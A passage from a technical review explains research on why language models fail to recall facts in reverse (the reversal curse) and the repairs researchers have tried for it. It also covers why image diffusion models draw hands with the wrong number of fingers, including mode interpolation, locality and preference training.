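The proof holds even when the training set contains other pairs in both directions, which fits what Berglund and colleagues found with their 30 extra people. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. It did no better than a uniform guess on the missing direction of those 60.

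The two analyses differ on what could repair the failure. In Zhu and colleagues' account, a model may need training sequences in which A follows B before it can predict A from B. In Ma and colleagues' model, W is the product of two trained matrices, so its cells are not independent and training on other sentences can change the reverse block. Both proofs cover only one-layer models and single-token names, so they show how the failure can arise, but not exactly how it arises in a large model.

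### Facts in the prompt

Models reverse facts easily when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a statement about a celebrity from their study, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked for the fact in reverse. Every model size scored between 96% and 100%. The models could evidently infer "B is A" from "A is B", but not when the fact was stored in their weights.

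Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a closer comparison by using the same data for both methods. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities or put the entire dataset in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave to the right name and three wrong ones. With the data in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect, but after fine-tuning it was right almost 0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. It always favoured names that had come after a description in training, which the right name never had.

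The difference likely arises because the prompt contains both halves of the fact, so attention can find the film title and copy the name next to it. Without the fact in the prompt, the network has to produce the name from the title alone, and training on the forward sentence did not create that link.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning is sometimes smaller. Lampinen and colleagues found that putting facts in the prompt had less of an advantage over fine-tuning when the facts compared nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuned models also did better than chance at reversing some facts when those facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" might infer "eagles are a type of bird" partly from "eagles have wings". *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that small GPT-2 models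 can fail to reverse a father-and-son relation even when it is in the prompt.

### What current models do

Recent models still recall facts less well in reverse, but the gap is much smaller than GPT-4's. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They then asked about the stored facts without that passage, both in Wikipedia's order and in reverse.

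Without written-out reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. All but one of the 13 models also recalled more in the original order. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its recall rose 12 percentage points in the original order and 19 in reverse, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

Obscure facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if the model got it right in both directions, with two phrasings of each. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro met that standard for 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 83% and 96%.

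These results probably understate the problem for facts a model has seen in only one order, because even an obscure Wikipedia fact may appear in the reverse order elsewhere in the training data. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, controlled the order by fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities. They also trained it to produce the names at random, so that it could give any of them as an answer. Without reasoning, it still failed to name people from their descriptions, even with 16 attempts per question.

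Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to reason at length before answering. This helped, but accuracy stayed well below what it was when the facts were in the prompt. For example, when asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model listed one celebrity after another in its reasoning, recalled what each was known for, and rejected those that didn't match. It recalled each fact in its original order, so it was searching through forward facts and had not learned the reverse one.

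The same strategy offers another explanation for a result that Calderon and colleagues emphasise. When they offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it, which would make the reversal curse an expression failure. But a model with four bands to choose from could check where each played its first concert, and so answer correctly without a stored link from the venue to the band.

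Searching works only if the right candidate comes up and the model recalls its description correctly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that false facts in a model's reasoning make a false final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that models don't search as well as they could by default. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could run through film stars and recall each one's mother. If her son were as little known as she is, the model would have far more names to try and less chance of reaching the right one.

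## Repairs of one-way recall and what they show

A reasoning model can search through forward facts for a reverse answer, but the reverse fact is still missing from its weights. Researchers have tried several ways to add it during training. Because these repairs change different things, comparing them provides evidence about the cause of one-way recall.

### Reversed facts and reversed text

The most direct repair is to add sentences that give the facts in the missing order. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, most of which were new to the model. They scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. On questions that reversed the order of the article, the model scored 28% after training on the articles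 alone. Adding ten paraphrases of each article in the original order raised this to 40%, while ten paraphrases that changed the order raised it to 63%. The order of the information clearly matters, but this repair required another AI model to write all the paraphrases and people to check them.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to reverse the training text, so no one has to write the reversed sentences. "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" becomes "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington", with each name kept intact. The model trains on both versions. In the reversed version, the name follows the title, so the loss now includes the probability of the name given the title.

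Keeping names intact was essential. On an artificial task with names made of code words, reversing the text word by word gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. When the program kept the names whole, accuracy was 100% for both. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order also worked if a chunk could be as long as a name.

Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented celebrities. When the training text put the name first, ordinary fine-tuning left the model with 0% accuracy at naming a celebrity from a description. Training on text reversed with names kept intact raised this to 89.7%, and reversing the text in random chunks raised it to 99.0%. When the training text put the description first, the model had to produce the whole description from a name. Keeping names intact raised accuracy only from 4% to 6%, but using chunks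 of up to 25 tokens, long enough to hold a description, raised it to 70%.

After training on reversed biographies with intact names, a model named a person from all six biographical details 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from them together.

Reversed text also uses up training time. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and another on 1 trillion tokens read in both directions. With ten attempts per question, the model trained in both directions named the celebrity child of a given parent 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary model. However, it averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, while the ordinary model averaged 49.4%. Finding names took so much computation that the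 researchers kept them intact in only 5% of the reversed text.

Other groups have had less success. When Pan and colleagues tried reversed text with intact names on Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored only 12.5% at naming invented celebrities from their descriptions. The two experiments used different models and scoring rules, and it is unclear which difference explains the lower score.

Reversed text can also teach falsehoods, because "Alice likes Bob" becomes "Bob likes Alice". Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues tested this in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) with chains of three items, asking which item came before or after the middle one. A model trained on unmarked reversed text confused the two neighbours 44% of the time. Putting markers around the reversed passages eliminated the errors.

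### Predicting hidden words

Another approach is to hide some of the words in a sentence and train the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Given "___ is the director of A Journey Through Time", the model has to produce the name from the title, so nobody has to reverse the text.

Results depend heavily on how many tokens are hidden. In an artificial recall task, Kitouni and colleagues found that hiding a fixed share of the tokens gave about 22% accuracy in both directions, while drawing a new share at random for each example, from none to all, gave 100%. With a low fixed share, a long name is rarely hidden in full, so the model can complete it from the visible part. The random share also helped with birth dates, where reversed text had failed. On 10,000 invented biographies, the model named 68% of people from their birth date, compared with 0% for next-token training.

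Masked diffusion language models use this kind of training to generate text. They resemble the diffusion models that make pictures, but they hide words instead of adding noise. The model starts with all the words hidden and fills them in over several steps.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with three next-token models. All five recalled at least 83% of one set of facts in the direction they were fine-tuned on. In reverse, LLaDA recalled 81.5% and Dream 35%, while none of the next-token models exceeded 3%. Dream's developers had started from a next-token model, which may explain why it did worse than LLaDA.

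It isn't obvious why hiding words should help this much. Training on "A is B" includes the exercise "___ is B", where the blank comes before B. A reverse question has the form "B is ___", with the blank after it. The paper explains the transfer in a one-layer model, where a visible word B contributes the following amount to the score of a candidate answer A:

contribution = attention from the blank to B × Y(A, B)

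Y(A, B) is a stored weight that measures how strongly B supports A. Most current language models use a word's position only when they compute attention, so Y(A, B) is the same whether the blank comes before or after B. Training a model to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A raises this weight, which the model can then use to complete "B is ___". In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, next-token training on "A is B" strengthens only the opposite weight, Y(B, A).

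The paper tests this by changing how a one-layer model represents position. The training sequences always put the answer before the clue, and the test reversed that order. When positions were added directly to each word's representation, which makes the stored weight depend on position, accuracy on the reversed order was 11.5%. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the method LLaDA and Dream use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, in which position only adds a fixed amount to the attention score. A next-token model scored 0%.

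The theory guarantees only that a small training step in one order also lowers the loss in the other, as far as the shared weights are concerned. It doesn't predict final accuracy or explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

That second problem probably accounts for much of what remains. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 parent–child pairs and then on questions, all in one direction. It answered 92% of "Who is A's parent?" questions but only 46.7% of "Who is B's child?" questions and 24.9% of "Whose parent is B?" questions. It also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", even though this asks for the parent, as the training questions did. Much of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar wording rather than reversal.

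He and colleagues tried to repair this by always hiding whole names and adding a few hundred examples of reversed facts and inverse relations. Accuracy on the two reverse questions rose by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points. In a similar test on companies and their chief executives, reverse accuracy was below 1% before the repair and below 3% after. A masked diffusion model can evidently still have a severe reversal curse. The question training may have contributed, since it hid only the answers and so trained the model in one direction for 50 passes through the data.

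Masked fine-tuning, a method from Pan and colleagues, also trains next-token models on hidden words. The prompt contains a copy of a text with some words hidden, and the model learns to write out the full text. Because the title is in the prompt before the model produces the name, the ordinary next-token loss covers the reverse direction. On reverse questions about 100 invented biographies, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.8%, up from 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the Wikipedia articles it scored 93%, compared with 63% from reordered paraphrases. Pan and colleagues report the best score reached at any point in training, which somewhat inflates the results for every method.

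### Whether the two directions share one memory

A person who knows that Daphne Barrington directed a film seems to have a single piece of knowledge that they can recall from either her name or the film. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether training a model to predict hidden words gives it similar knowledge. They compared next-token training, masked modelling (which hides words and predicts them directly) and masked fine-tuning on four datasets. In each dataset, many facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one.

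Next-token training stayed near 0% on the reversed test facts. The simplest dataset, made of three-symbol statements, included 19,800 other facts in both directions, so even a huge number of examples of reversal did not teach the general rule. The other two methods did much better:

| Dataset | Masked modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, if the source is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
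| Three-symbol statements | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two masked methods also did better on the fourth dataset, a hierarchy of nonsense categories, but that dataset was unsuitable for the test in the last column. The gap between the two methods on the second and third datasets may come from the models rather than the methods, because masked modelling used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and masked fine-tuning used a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

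The last column is the most informative. It shows what happened when Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training but never hid the "source", the A in "A is B" that a reverse question asks for, while still hiding other words. Reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets, so training on A and B together, with attention running in both directions, was not enough for reverse recall.

Part of this effect extends beyond reversal. When the researchers never hid B during masked modelling, the model could not complete even "A is ___", a sentence it had seen throughout training, because it had never learned to produce B. This can't fully explain the result for masked fine-tuning, where the model did write A during training, although it could copy A from the prompt.

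The successful models had learned more than a loose association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed the false sentence "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp".

To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity at the point where each answer was due. They measured how far the activity for a fact was from the activity for its reverse, averaged over 20 facts, and compared this with the distance to other facts. A fact and its reverse were far apart, and in masked modelling the reverse was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

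The representations of a fact's forward and reverse versions could be far apart and still differ by a similar offset across many facts. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activity for each reverse fact from the activity for its forward version, then fitted a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. The probe could not distinguish them from differences between unrelated facts with masked fine-tuning, or from differences between facts about the same person or thing with masked modelling.

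Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence supports this but isn't decisive. The answer to the forward question is B and the answer to the reverse question is A, so the activity just before the answer should differ somewhat even if both draw on the same memory. A linear probe could also miss a more complicated connection. The two measurements also give different results for which method groups facts more strongly by the person or thing they are about.

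The conclusion is compatible with the theory of masked diffusion, although that theory describes shared storage. In that theory, the same weight from B to A is used wherever the blank appears, but the weight from A to B is separate. Training on hidden words can set both weights from a single sentence, because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't state the reverse facts. Their identity bridge adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences don't mention a marriage, but they change which weights training tends to produce.

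The one-layer model with two couples shows how. As before, each right answer must win by at least 1, and training favours the smallest nuclear norm. The part of the weight matrix that tells the couples apart reduces to four numbers. Each is the weight on the right person minus the weight on their counterpart in the other couple:

| | Question names the wife | Question names the husband |
|---|---|---|
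| Advantage of the right wife | p | g |
| Advantage of the right husband | q | r |

The number g represents the reverse knowledge. With only the forward facts, q is 1 and the other three numbers are zero, because any reverse knowledge would add its full size to the norm.

The bridge sentences require p and r to be at least 1 as well. With all three at 1, the norm becomes

√(4 + (1 − g)²)

which falls from 2.24 when g is 0 to 2 when g is 1. If all four numbers are equal, a single channel can carry them, so leaving out the reverse knowledge now costs more than including it. Raising g makes the rest of the matrix slightly more expensive, so the best value lies in between. Solving Ma and colleagues' minimisation problem numerically for two couples gives g ≈ 0.44. For Bob's wife, Alice then scores 0.86 and Carol 0.42, while both men score below zero.

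Theorem 3.4 extends this to two or more couples. If the minimisation problem has a single solution, the correct wife scores higher than every other candidate. When Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ten couples with the bridge sentences, it answered all the reverse questions correctly.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the column for "wife" is the exact negative of the column for "husband". If "wife" had an independent column instead, no training sentence would use it, so it would stay near zero. The question about Bob's wife would then produce the same scores as "The name of Bob is", and the model would answer "Bob". In the proof, the bridge identifies the right couple, but the switch from husband to wife comes from the assumption.

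The proof also holds attention fixed, so the relation always counts as much as the name. In a real model, attention is trained too, so the model could learn to ignore the relation and copy the name.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 couples. With bridge sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse facts. When asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time.

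A different wording worked much better, raising reverse accuracy to about 50%, compared with almost zero after training on the forward facts alone. The researchers replaced the sentence about Alice with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", kept "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated each forward fact six times as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". These sentences give "Alice's husband" and "Bob" the same name, which implies that they have the same wife. A parallel test with parents and children gave similar results.

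The tasks that Ma and colleagues call real-world use real names paired at random. They scored the model on the share of reverse questions it answered correctly, using a fixed wording. They also searched for the best training settings and mention no separate questions for that search, so the 50% figure may be somewhat too high. Accuracy also depended strongly on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number, but about 10% for names of three tokens.

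The successful sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", also adds some information. It shows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", which the forward facts alone do not show. It doesn't reveal that Bob's wife is Alice, because it is true whoever Alice's husband is.

### What the partial success of the bridge implies

Many researchers have treated one-way recall as a built-in limit of language models, and Kitouni and colleagues call it "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective". The identity bridge kept the transformer architecture and the next-token loss and added no reverse facts, yet the model recovered about half of them. So neither the architecture nor the loss is enough to explain the failure.

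The optimiser matters too. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, also favours a small nuclear norm. With the same bridge sentences and the same loss, Ma and colleagues measured a reverse accuracy of 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. A researcher who had tried only 0.15 might have concluded that the bridge sentences hardly helped. The limit came from the combination of data, objective and optimiser, and changing one of them could weaken it.

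The bridge also narrows the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that their models needed practice at producing A before they could recall it in reverse. The bridge sentences gave that practice, but Bob's name never appeared in the same text as the request for his wife. Direct training on the reverse prediction is thus the most reliable repair, though not the only possible one.

Golovneva and colleagues used reversed text, Pan and colleagues used hidden words, and Ma and colleagues used bridge sentences. In next-token models, all three repairs had to cover each fact individually. A developer who adds thousands of reversed facts about celebrities should therefore expect little improvement on the facts left out.

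## Malformed hands in generated images

When an image generator draws a malformed hand, the gap in its training data is hard to identify because most photographs of people include hands. The gap is easier to identify when a language model can't recall a fact in reverse, since the missing data is a sentence that states the fact in that order.

### The data explanation and the repairs since 2023

A common explanation is that training photographs teach a model little about fingers. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) summarise the idea in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. Large image collections contain many hands, but each usually fills a small part of the picture, and objects such as cups often hide some of the fingers. Captions probably don't help much, because one like "A woman drinking coffee" doesn't describe her grip or mention that the cup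 hides two of her fingers. The model therefore trains on many accurate pictures in which only three fingers of a hand are visible and nothing marks the others as hidden.

Hands also provide a weaker training signal because they are small. A hand that fills 1% of the picture supplies only about 1% of the values in the loss, so a model can get the fingers badly wrong and still have a low loss.

Since 2023, researchers have tried most of the fixes this explanation suggests. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. HyperHuman (2023) and CosmicMan (2024) used large collections of pictures of people with detailed annotations. HumanSD (2023) gave the generator a skeleton to follow. MoLE (2024) added specialised components for hands and faces, and FairHuman (2025) added separate training objectives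 for them.

Other tools, such as HumanRefiner (2024) and RealisHuman (2025), find malformed body parts after the picture is generated and redraw them. According to *DigitCode* (2026), which proposes a way to correct single fingers, the standard fix still redraws the whole hand without identifying the faulty finger.

Researchers have also labelled anatomical errors in generated pictures. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) compares five collections of pictures labelled this way, the largest of which has about 184,000 pictures. A developer can train a detector on such labels and use it to discard bad pictures or to reward a generator for good ones.

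### Wrong finger counts after training on five-fingered hands

If small and half-hidden hands were the whole problem, a model trained on large, clear pictures of complete hands should draw five fingers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. They collected 5,050 photographs, each showing one hand with all five fingers visible. They used these to fine-tune a diffusion model that had previously learned to generate faces, then had it draw 5,050 new hands. One program set aside hands too distorted to count, and another counted the fingers on the rest.

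The researchers varied the number of steps from noise to picture and the solver, which is the rule for calculating each step. A second-order solver does extra calculation to follow the path more accurately. The last column below divides the wrong counts by the number of countable hands:

| Solver | Steps | Wrong count | Too distorted to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
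| First-order | 25 | 12.95% | 18.06% | 15.8% |
| First-order | 50 | 13.85% | 12.51% | 15.8% |
| First-order | 100 | 14.55% | 10.63% | 16.3% |
| Second-order | 25 | 14.48% | 9.33% | 16.0% |
| Second-order | 50 | 15.99% | 7.22% | 17.2% |
| Second-order | 100 | 15.43% | 8.94% | 16.9% |
| DDPM (adds fresh noise at each step) | 1,000 | 10.75% | 2.39% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that going from 25 to 100 steps tends to make finger counts worse, but the last column suggests a milder conclusion. With more steps, fewer hands are too distorted to count, and some of the hands that become countable have the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the first-order solver's error rate hardly changed. Even with 1,000 steps, about one hand in nine had the wrong count. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the counting program accepts a hand with two thumbs and three fingers.

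No picture in the fine-tuning data showed a hidden, missing or extra finger, so the model can't have copied its errors from that data. Too little training doesn't explain the errors either, since the training was long enough to show the model each picture about 4,000 times.

However, 5,050 photographs is a small dataset for something as flexible as a hand. It can't include every combination of pose, angle and lighting, so gaps in coverage could still explain some of the errors. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with larger sets, so it is unclear whether 11% is close to an error floor.

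The study's results on simpler datasets suggest that the difficulty of the object matters. A model trained on 30,000 pictures, each with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, broke that rule in 0.6% of its own pictures with 1,000 steps. The rate was 5% for pictures of mugs, apples and clocks under the same rule. The comparison with hands is rough because the hand dataset was also one-sixth the size.

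Fu and colleagues then tried a fix called joint diffusion, in which the model generates a hand together with its mask, a plain outline that separates the hand from the background. The mask shows the number of fingers without skin or shadow. With the first- and second-order solvers, wrong finger counts fell from 13–16% to 9.7–11.4%, and hands too distorted to count fell from 7–18% to 2–5%. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since the joint model trained for 120,000 steps and the original for 80,000.

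The repair was less reliable on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same hands, it drew the wrong number of fingers 34–36% of the time. Joint diffusion lowered the rate to 28–33% with 25 or 50 steps. With 100 steps, it raised the rate from 36.3% to 41.5% with one solver and from 33.6% to 35.6% with the other. The researchers froze most of the network while adding the masks, so the experiment doesn't show what full training would do.

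These results also show that developers who compare image generators by a standard score can end up choosing the one that draws worse hands. The score, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Among the six settings with 25 to 100 steps, the one with the best FID had the most wrong finger counts, and the one with the worst FID had the fewest. Joint diffusion improved the counts but worsened the FID in every setting.

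### Blending between groups of training pictures

To see how a model can draw six fingers after seeing only five, it helps to know what a perfect learner would do. Suppose a training picture has had noise of size s added to it, and the model has to guess the original. With a finite training set, the guess that minimises the loss has an exact formula (leaving out a scaling factor):

best guess = the sum of wᵢ × (training picture i), where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2s²)

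Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture i, and the weights add up to 1. As the noise shrinks, the nearest training picture gets almost all the weight, so the model ends up copying that picture. A perfect learner trained on Fu and colleagues' photographs would always draw five fingers, but only by copying hands it had seen. Real networks produce new pictures because they fall short of this ideal, and the wrong finger counts must come from the same shortfall.

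Aithal and colleagues argue that networks fall short by smoothing over sharp changes. Take a training set that contains only the numbers 1 and 2, in equal amounts. For a noisy value x, the formula becomes:

best guess = 1 + 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1.5) / s²))

If x is 1.6, the best guess is 1.60 when s is 0.5 and 2.00 when s is 0.1. Near the end of generation, the best guess jumps from 1 to 2 as x passes 1.5. A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope instead. Its guess for a value near 1.5 is then also near 1.5, so the value stays there, although the training data contained nothing like it. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, because the result lies between two modes, or clusters, of the data.

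They demonstrated this by training a model on 50,000 numbers in narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. The trained model generated 100 million numbers, some of which fell in the gaps between clusters. When the researchers replaced the network's predictions with the exact formula, none did, so the fault was in what the network had learned and not in the sampling procedure. Values in the gaps became rarer with more training data, with more sampling steps, or when the clusters were further apart. Since more training data helped here, more pictures of hands might well reduce finger errors, even if the underlying cause is a bias towards smooth functions.

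Aithal and colleagues suggest that in pictures the blending happens in the network's internal representation, because blending two photographs pixel by pixel would give a double exposure rather than a sharp hand with six fingers. They trained a model on pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of the pictures it generated contained two of the same shape. On a two-dimensional map they made of the network's internal activity, pictures with two squares appeared between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom, as if the model had combined both positions. Such maps can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

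The researchers also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands from 190 people, who opened and closed their fingers against a white background. The model drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. By analogy with the squares, a blend of two finger positions might include fingers from both. But the researchers didn't map the model's internal activity for hands, and they present mode interpolation as a possible explanation for extra fingers in large image generators.

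Their theory predicts that if a picture gets stuck between clusters, the model's guess of the final result will keep changing late in generation. The researchers measured this change in 88 correct hands and 40 with the wrong number of fingers. Filtering out hands above a cut-off removed 80% of the wrong ones and kept 81% of the correct ones, which would lower the share of wrong hands from 31% to about 10%. The unstable guess does not contain the correct hand, so this is not an expression failure. A developer could still use the instability to decide when to discard a picture and start again with different noise.

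### Denoising in small patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose that the network falls short of the ideal in a different way, by using too little of the picture at a time. Their theory covers convolutional networks, which build their output from calculations on small neighbourhoods of pixels.

In the theory, the prediction for each pixel depends only on a small square patch around it. The calculation compares this patch with same-sized patches from anywhere in the training pictures, then moves the pixel's value towards the values at the centres of the closest matches. The weights follow the formula for the best guess, except that d is now the distance between two patches instead of two whole pictures. Distant pixels can therefore follow different training pictures. The result is a mosaic in which each patch resembles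 some training patch, but the whole picture may resemble nothing in the training set.

Suppose the only two training pictures are all black and all white. A perfect learner would reproduce one or the other. A model limited to patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce a huge number of black and white patterns, because it only requires each pixel to match the majority colour of the patch around it.

The patches shrink during generation. Kamb and Ganguli measured the area of the image that trained networks' predictions depended on, and found that it was wide at the start but less than about 5 pixels across near the end, roughly a sixth of the width of their pictures. At that late stage, the calculation that finishes one trouser leg doesn't depend on how many other legs the picture contains, so each leg can look right even when the number of legs is wrong.

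Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory's predictions of individual pictures by starting the theoretical model and a trained network from the same noise and comparing the results. Across several sets of small pictures, the theory typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the network's output. On pictures of clothing, both the model and the network produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes.

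The same reasoning would explain a hand with six well-drawn fingers, but the researchers did not test hands. Their theory also leaves out attention, which most current image generators use to connect distant parts of a picture. For one network with attention, the theory accounted for about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for a model that only copies training pictures. Where the theory predicted a jumbled mosaic, this network often produced a recognisable object. Attention evidently helps, but it is unclear how much of the locality problem remains in a large modern generator.

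*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* divides generation into an early and a late phase, separated by a short transition during which any purely local method must fail. The supporting experiments used handwritten digits. If hands behave similarly, a generator may need information about the whole hand mainly during that transition, when the hand's overall shape forms.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the pictures

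Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. Wrong finger counts would then result from an inductive bias in the architecture, and a different architecture should remove that bias. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025) that locality comes instead from the statistics of the training images.

Lukoianov and colleagues found almost identical patterns of locality in a U-Net (the usual convolutional design for diffusion models), a diffusion transformer and a simple linear formula with no neural network. They found this even though, as they point out, a U-Net can generally draw on the whole picture and transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels.

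The linear formula shows where the pattern can come from. It breaks a noisy picture down into the main patterns of variation in the training set, called principal components, and multiplies each by:

variance of the pattern / (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a variance of 1, a strong pattern with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, while a weak one with a variance of 0.1 keeps about 9%. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and distant pixels less so. The best linear estimate of a pixel therefore relies mostly on its neighbours, even though the formula allows it to use distant pixels too.

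Models trained on different pictures learn different patterns of dependence between pixels. In centred portraits, one eye is a good predictor of the other, and Lukoianov and colleagues found that models trained on these portraits linked pixels across the two eyes. The researchers also altered training pictures so that pixels along a W shape varied together, a change too slight for a person to notice. The trained model's predictions then depended on pixels in a W shape. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the data can determine which pixels a network relies on. A related paper, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, notes that diffusion models with different architectures tend to produce similar pictures when trained on the same data.

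So the cause may lie in the data even if the data cover hands well. Another million ordinary photographs of hands would have much the same relationships between neighbouring pixels, and so would encourage the same reliance on nearby pixels. Hands also move too much for their parts to have a fixed relationship like that between two eyes in a centred portrait. This may be why clear pictures of complete hands were not enough in the experiment by Fu and colleagues.

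These findings also don't rule out an inductive bias. Given the same pictures, a perfect learner would compare whole pictures and copy one of them. Correlations between pixels limit only a learner that relies on them, as both convolutional networks and transformers apparently do. Showing that this bias doesn't come from convolution leaves other possible sources, including the training objective, the optimiser and a general preference for simple functions.

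The dispute affects which repair to try. If convolution causes the malformed hands, a developer should change the network, but if the cause is the statistics of the pictures, it may help to change what the model has to generate. Joint diffusion could be an example of the second repair, because a mask removes the texture and leaves the shape of the whole hand. This is only a guess, since Lukoianov and colleagues measured which pixels influence each other and did not study errors in the number of fingers.

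### Preference pairs that differ in one body part

Li and colleagues changed the training signal. Preference data for image generators usually compares two pictures that a model made separately from the same prompt. One may have better hands, but the pictures also differ in lighting, clothing and composition, so the preference doesn't show which difference mattered.

The researchers instead made pairs of pictures that differed mainly in a single anatomical error. They started with generated pictures of people and removed those with implausible anatomy. To make the faulty version, they either had another model redraw one body part incorrectly or altered the skeleton that guided the picture and regenerated it. Eleven people checked about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept 10,652. Each pair included a mask marking the faulty area.

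The training method, a version of DPO, depends on how much the model has improved on each picture since training began:

gap = (fall in loss on the good picture) − (fall in loss on the faulty picture)

Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding the model for a larger gap, which in the experiments improved anatomy but made the pictures worse overall. Li and colleagues instead trained towards a small fixed gap. For FLUX.1-dev, the generator from the counting experiment at the start, they minimised (gap − 0.01)². They also gave the faulty area 11 times as much weight as the rest of the picture.

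To measure the result, they created HAF-Bench, a set of 500 prompts. It has 100 prompts for each of five subjects: basic anatomy, meaningful gestures, contact between parts of the body, contact with objects, and full-body poses. Gemini 3 Pro, an AI model from Google, judged whether each picture contained a severe and obvious anatomical error. People also rated the original models and those with the full repair:

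| | FLUX.1-dev, AI judge | FLUX.1-dev, people | SDXL, AI judge | SDXL, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.7% | 45.2% | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the good pictures | 39.1% | not tested | 82.0% | not tested |
| Preference training on the pairs | 28.9% | 26.8% | 76.4% | 85.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning on more than 10,000 checked pictures barely helped FLUX.1-dev. Adding the faulty versions and using ordinary DPO lowered the error rate to 29.3%, almost as far as the full method. The good pictures were the same in both cases, so the model had lacked a comparison that showed which details were wrong. However, the faulty pictures were also new data, so both the data and the objective changed.

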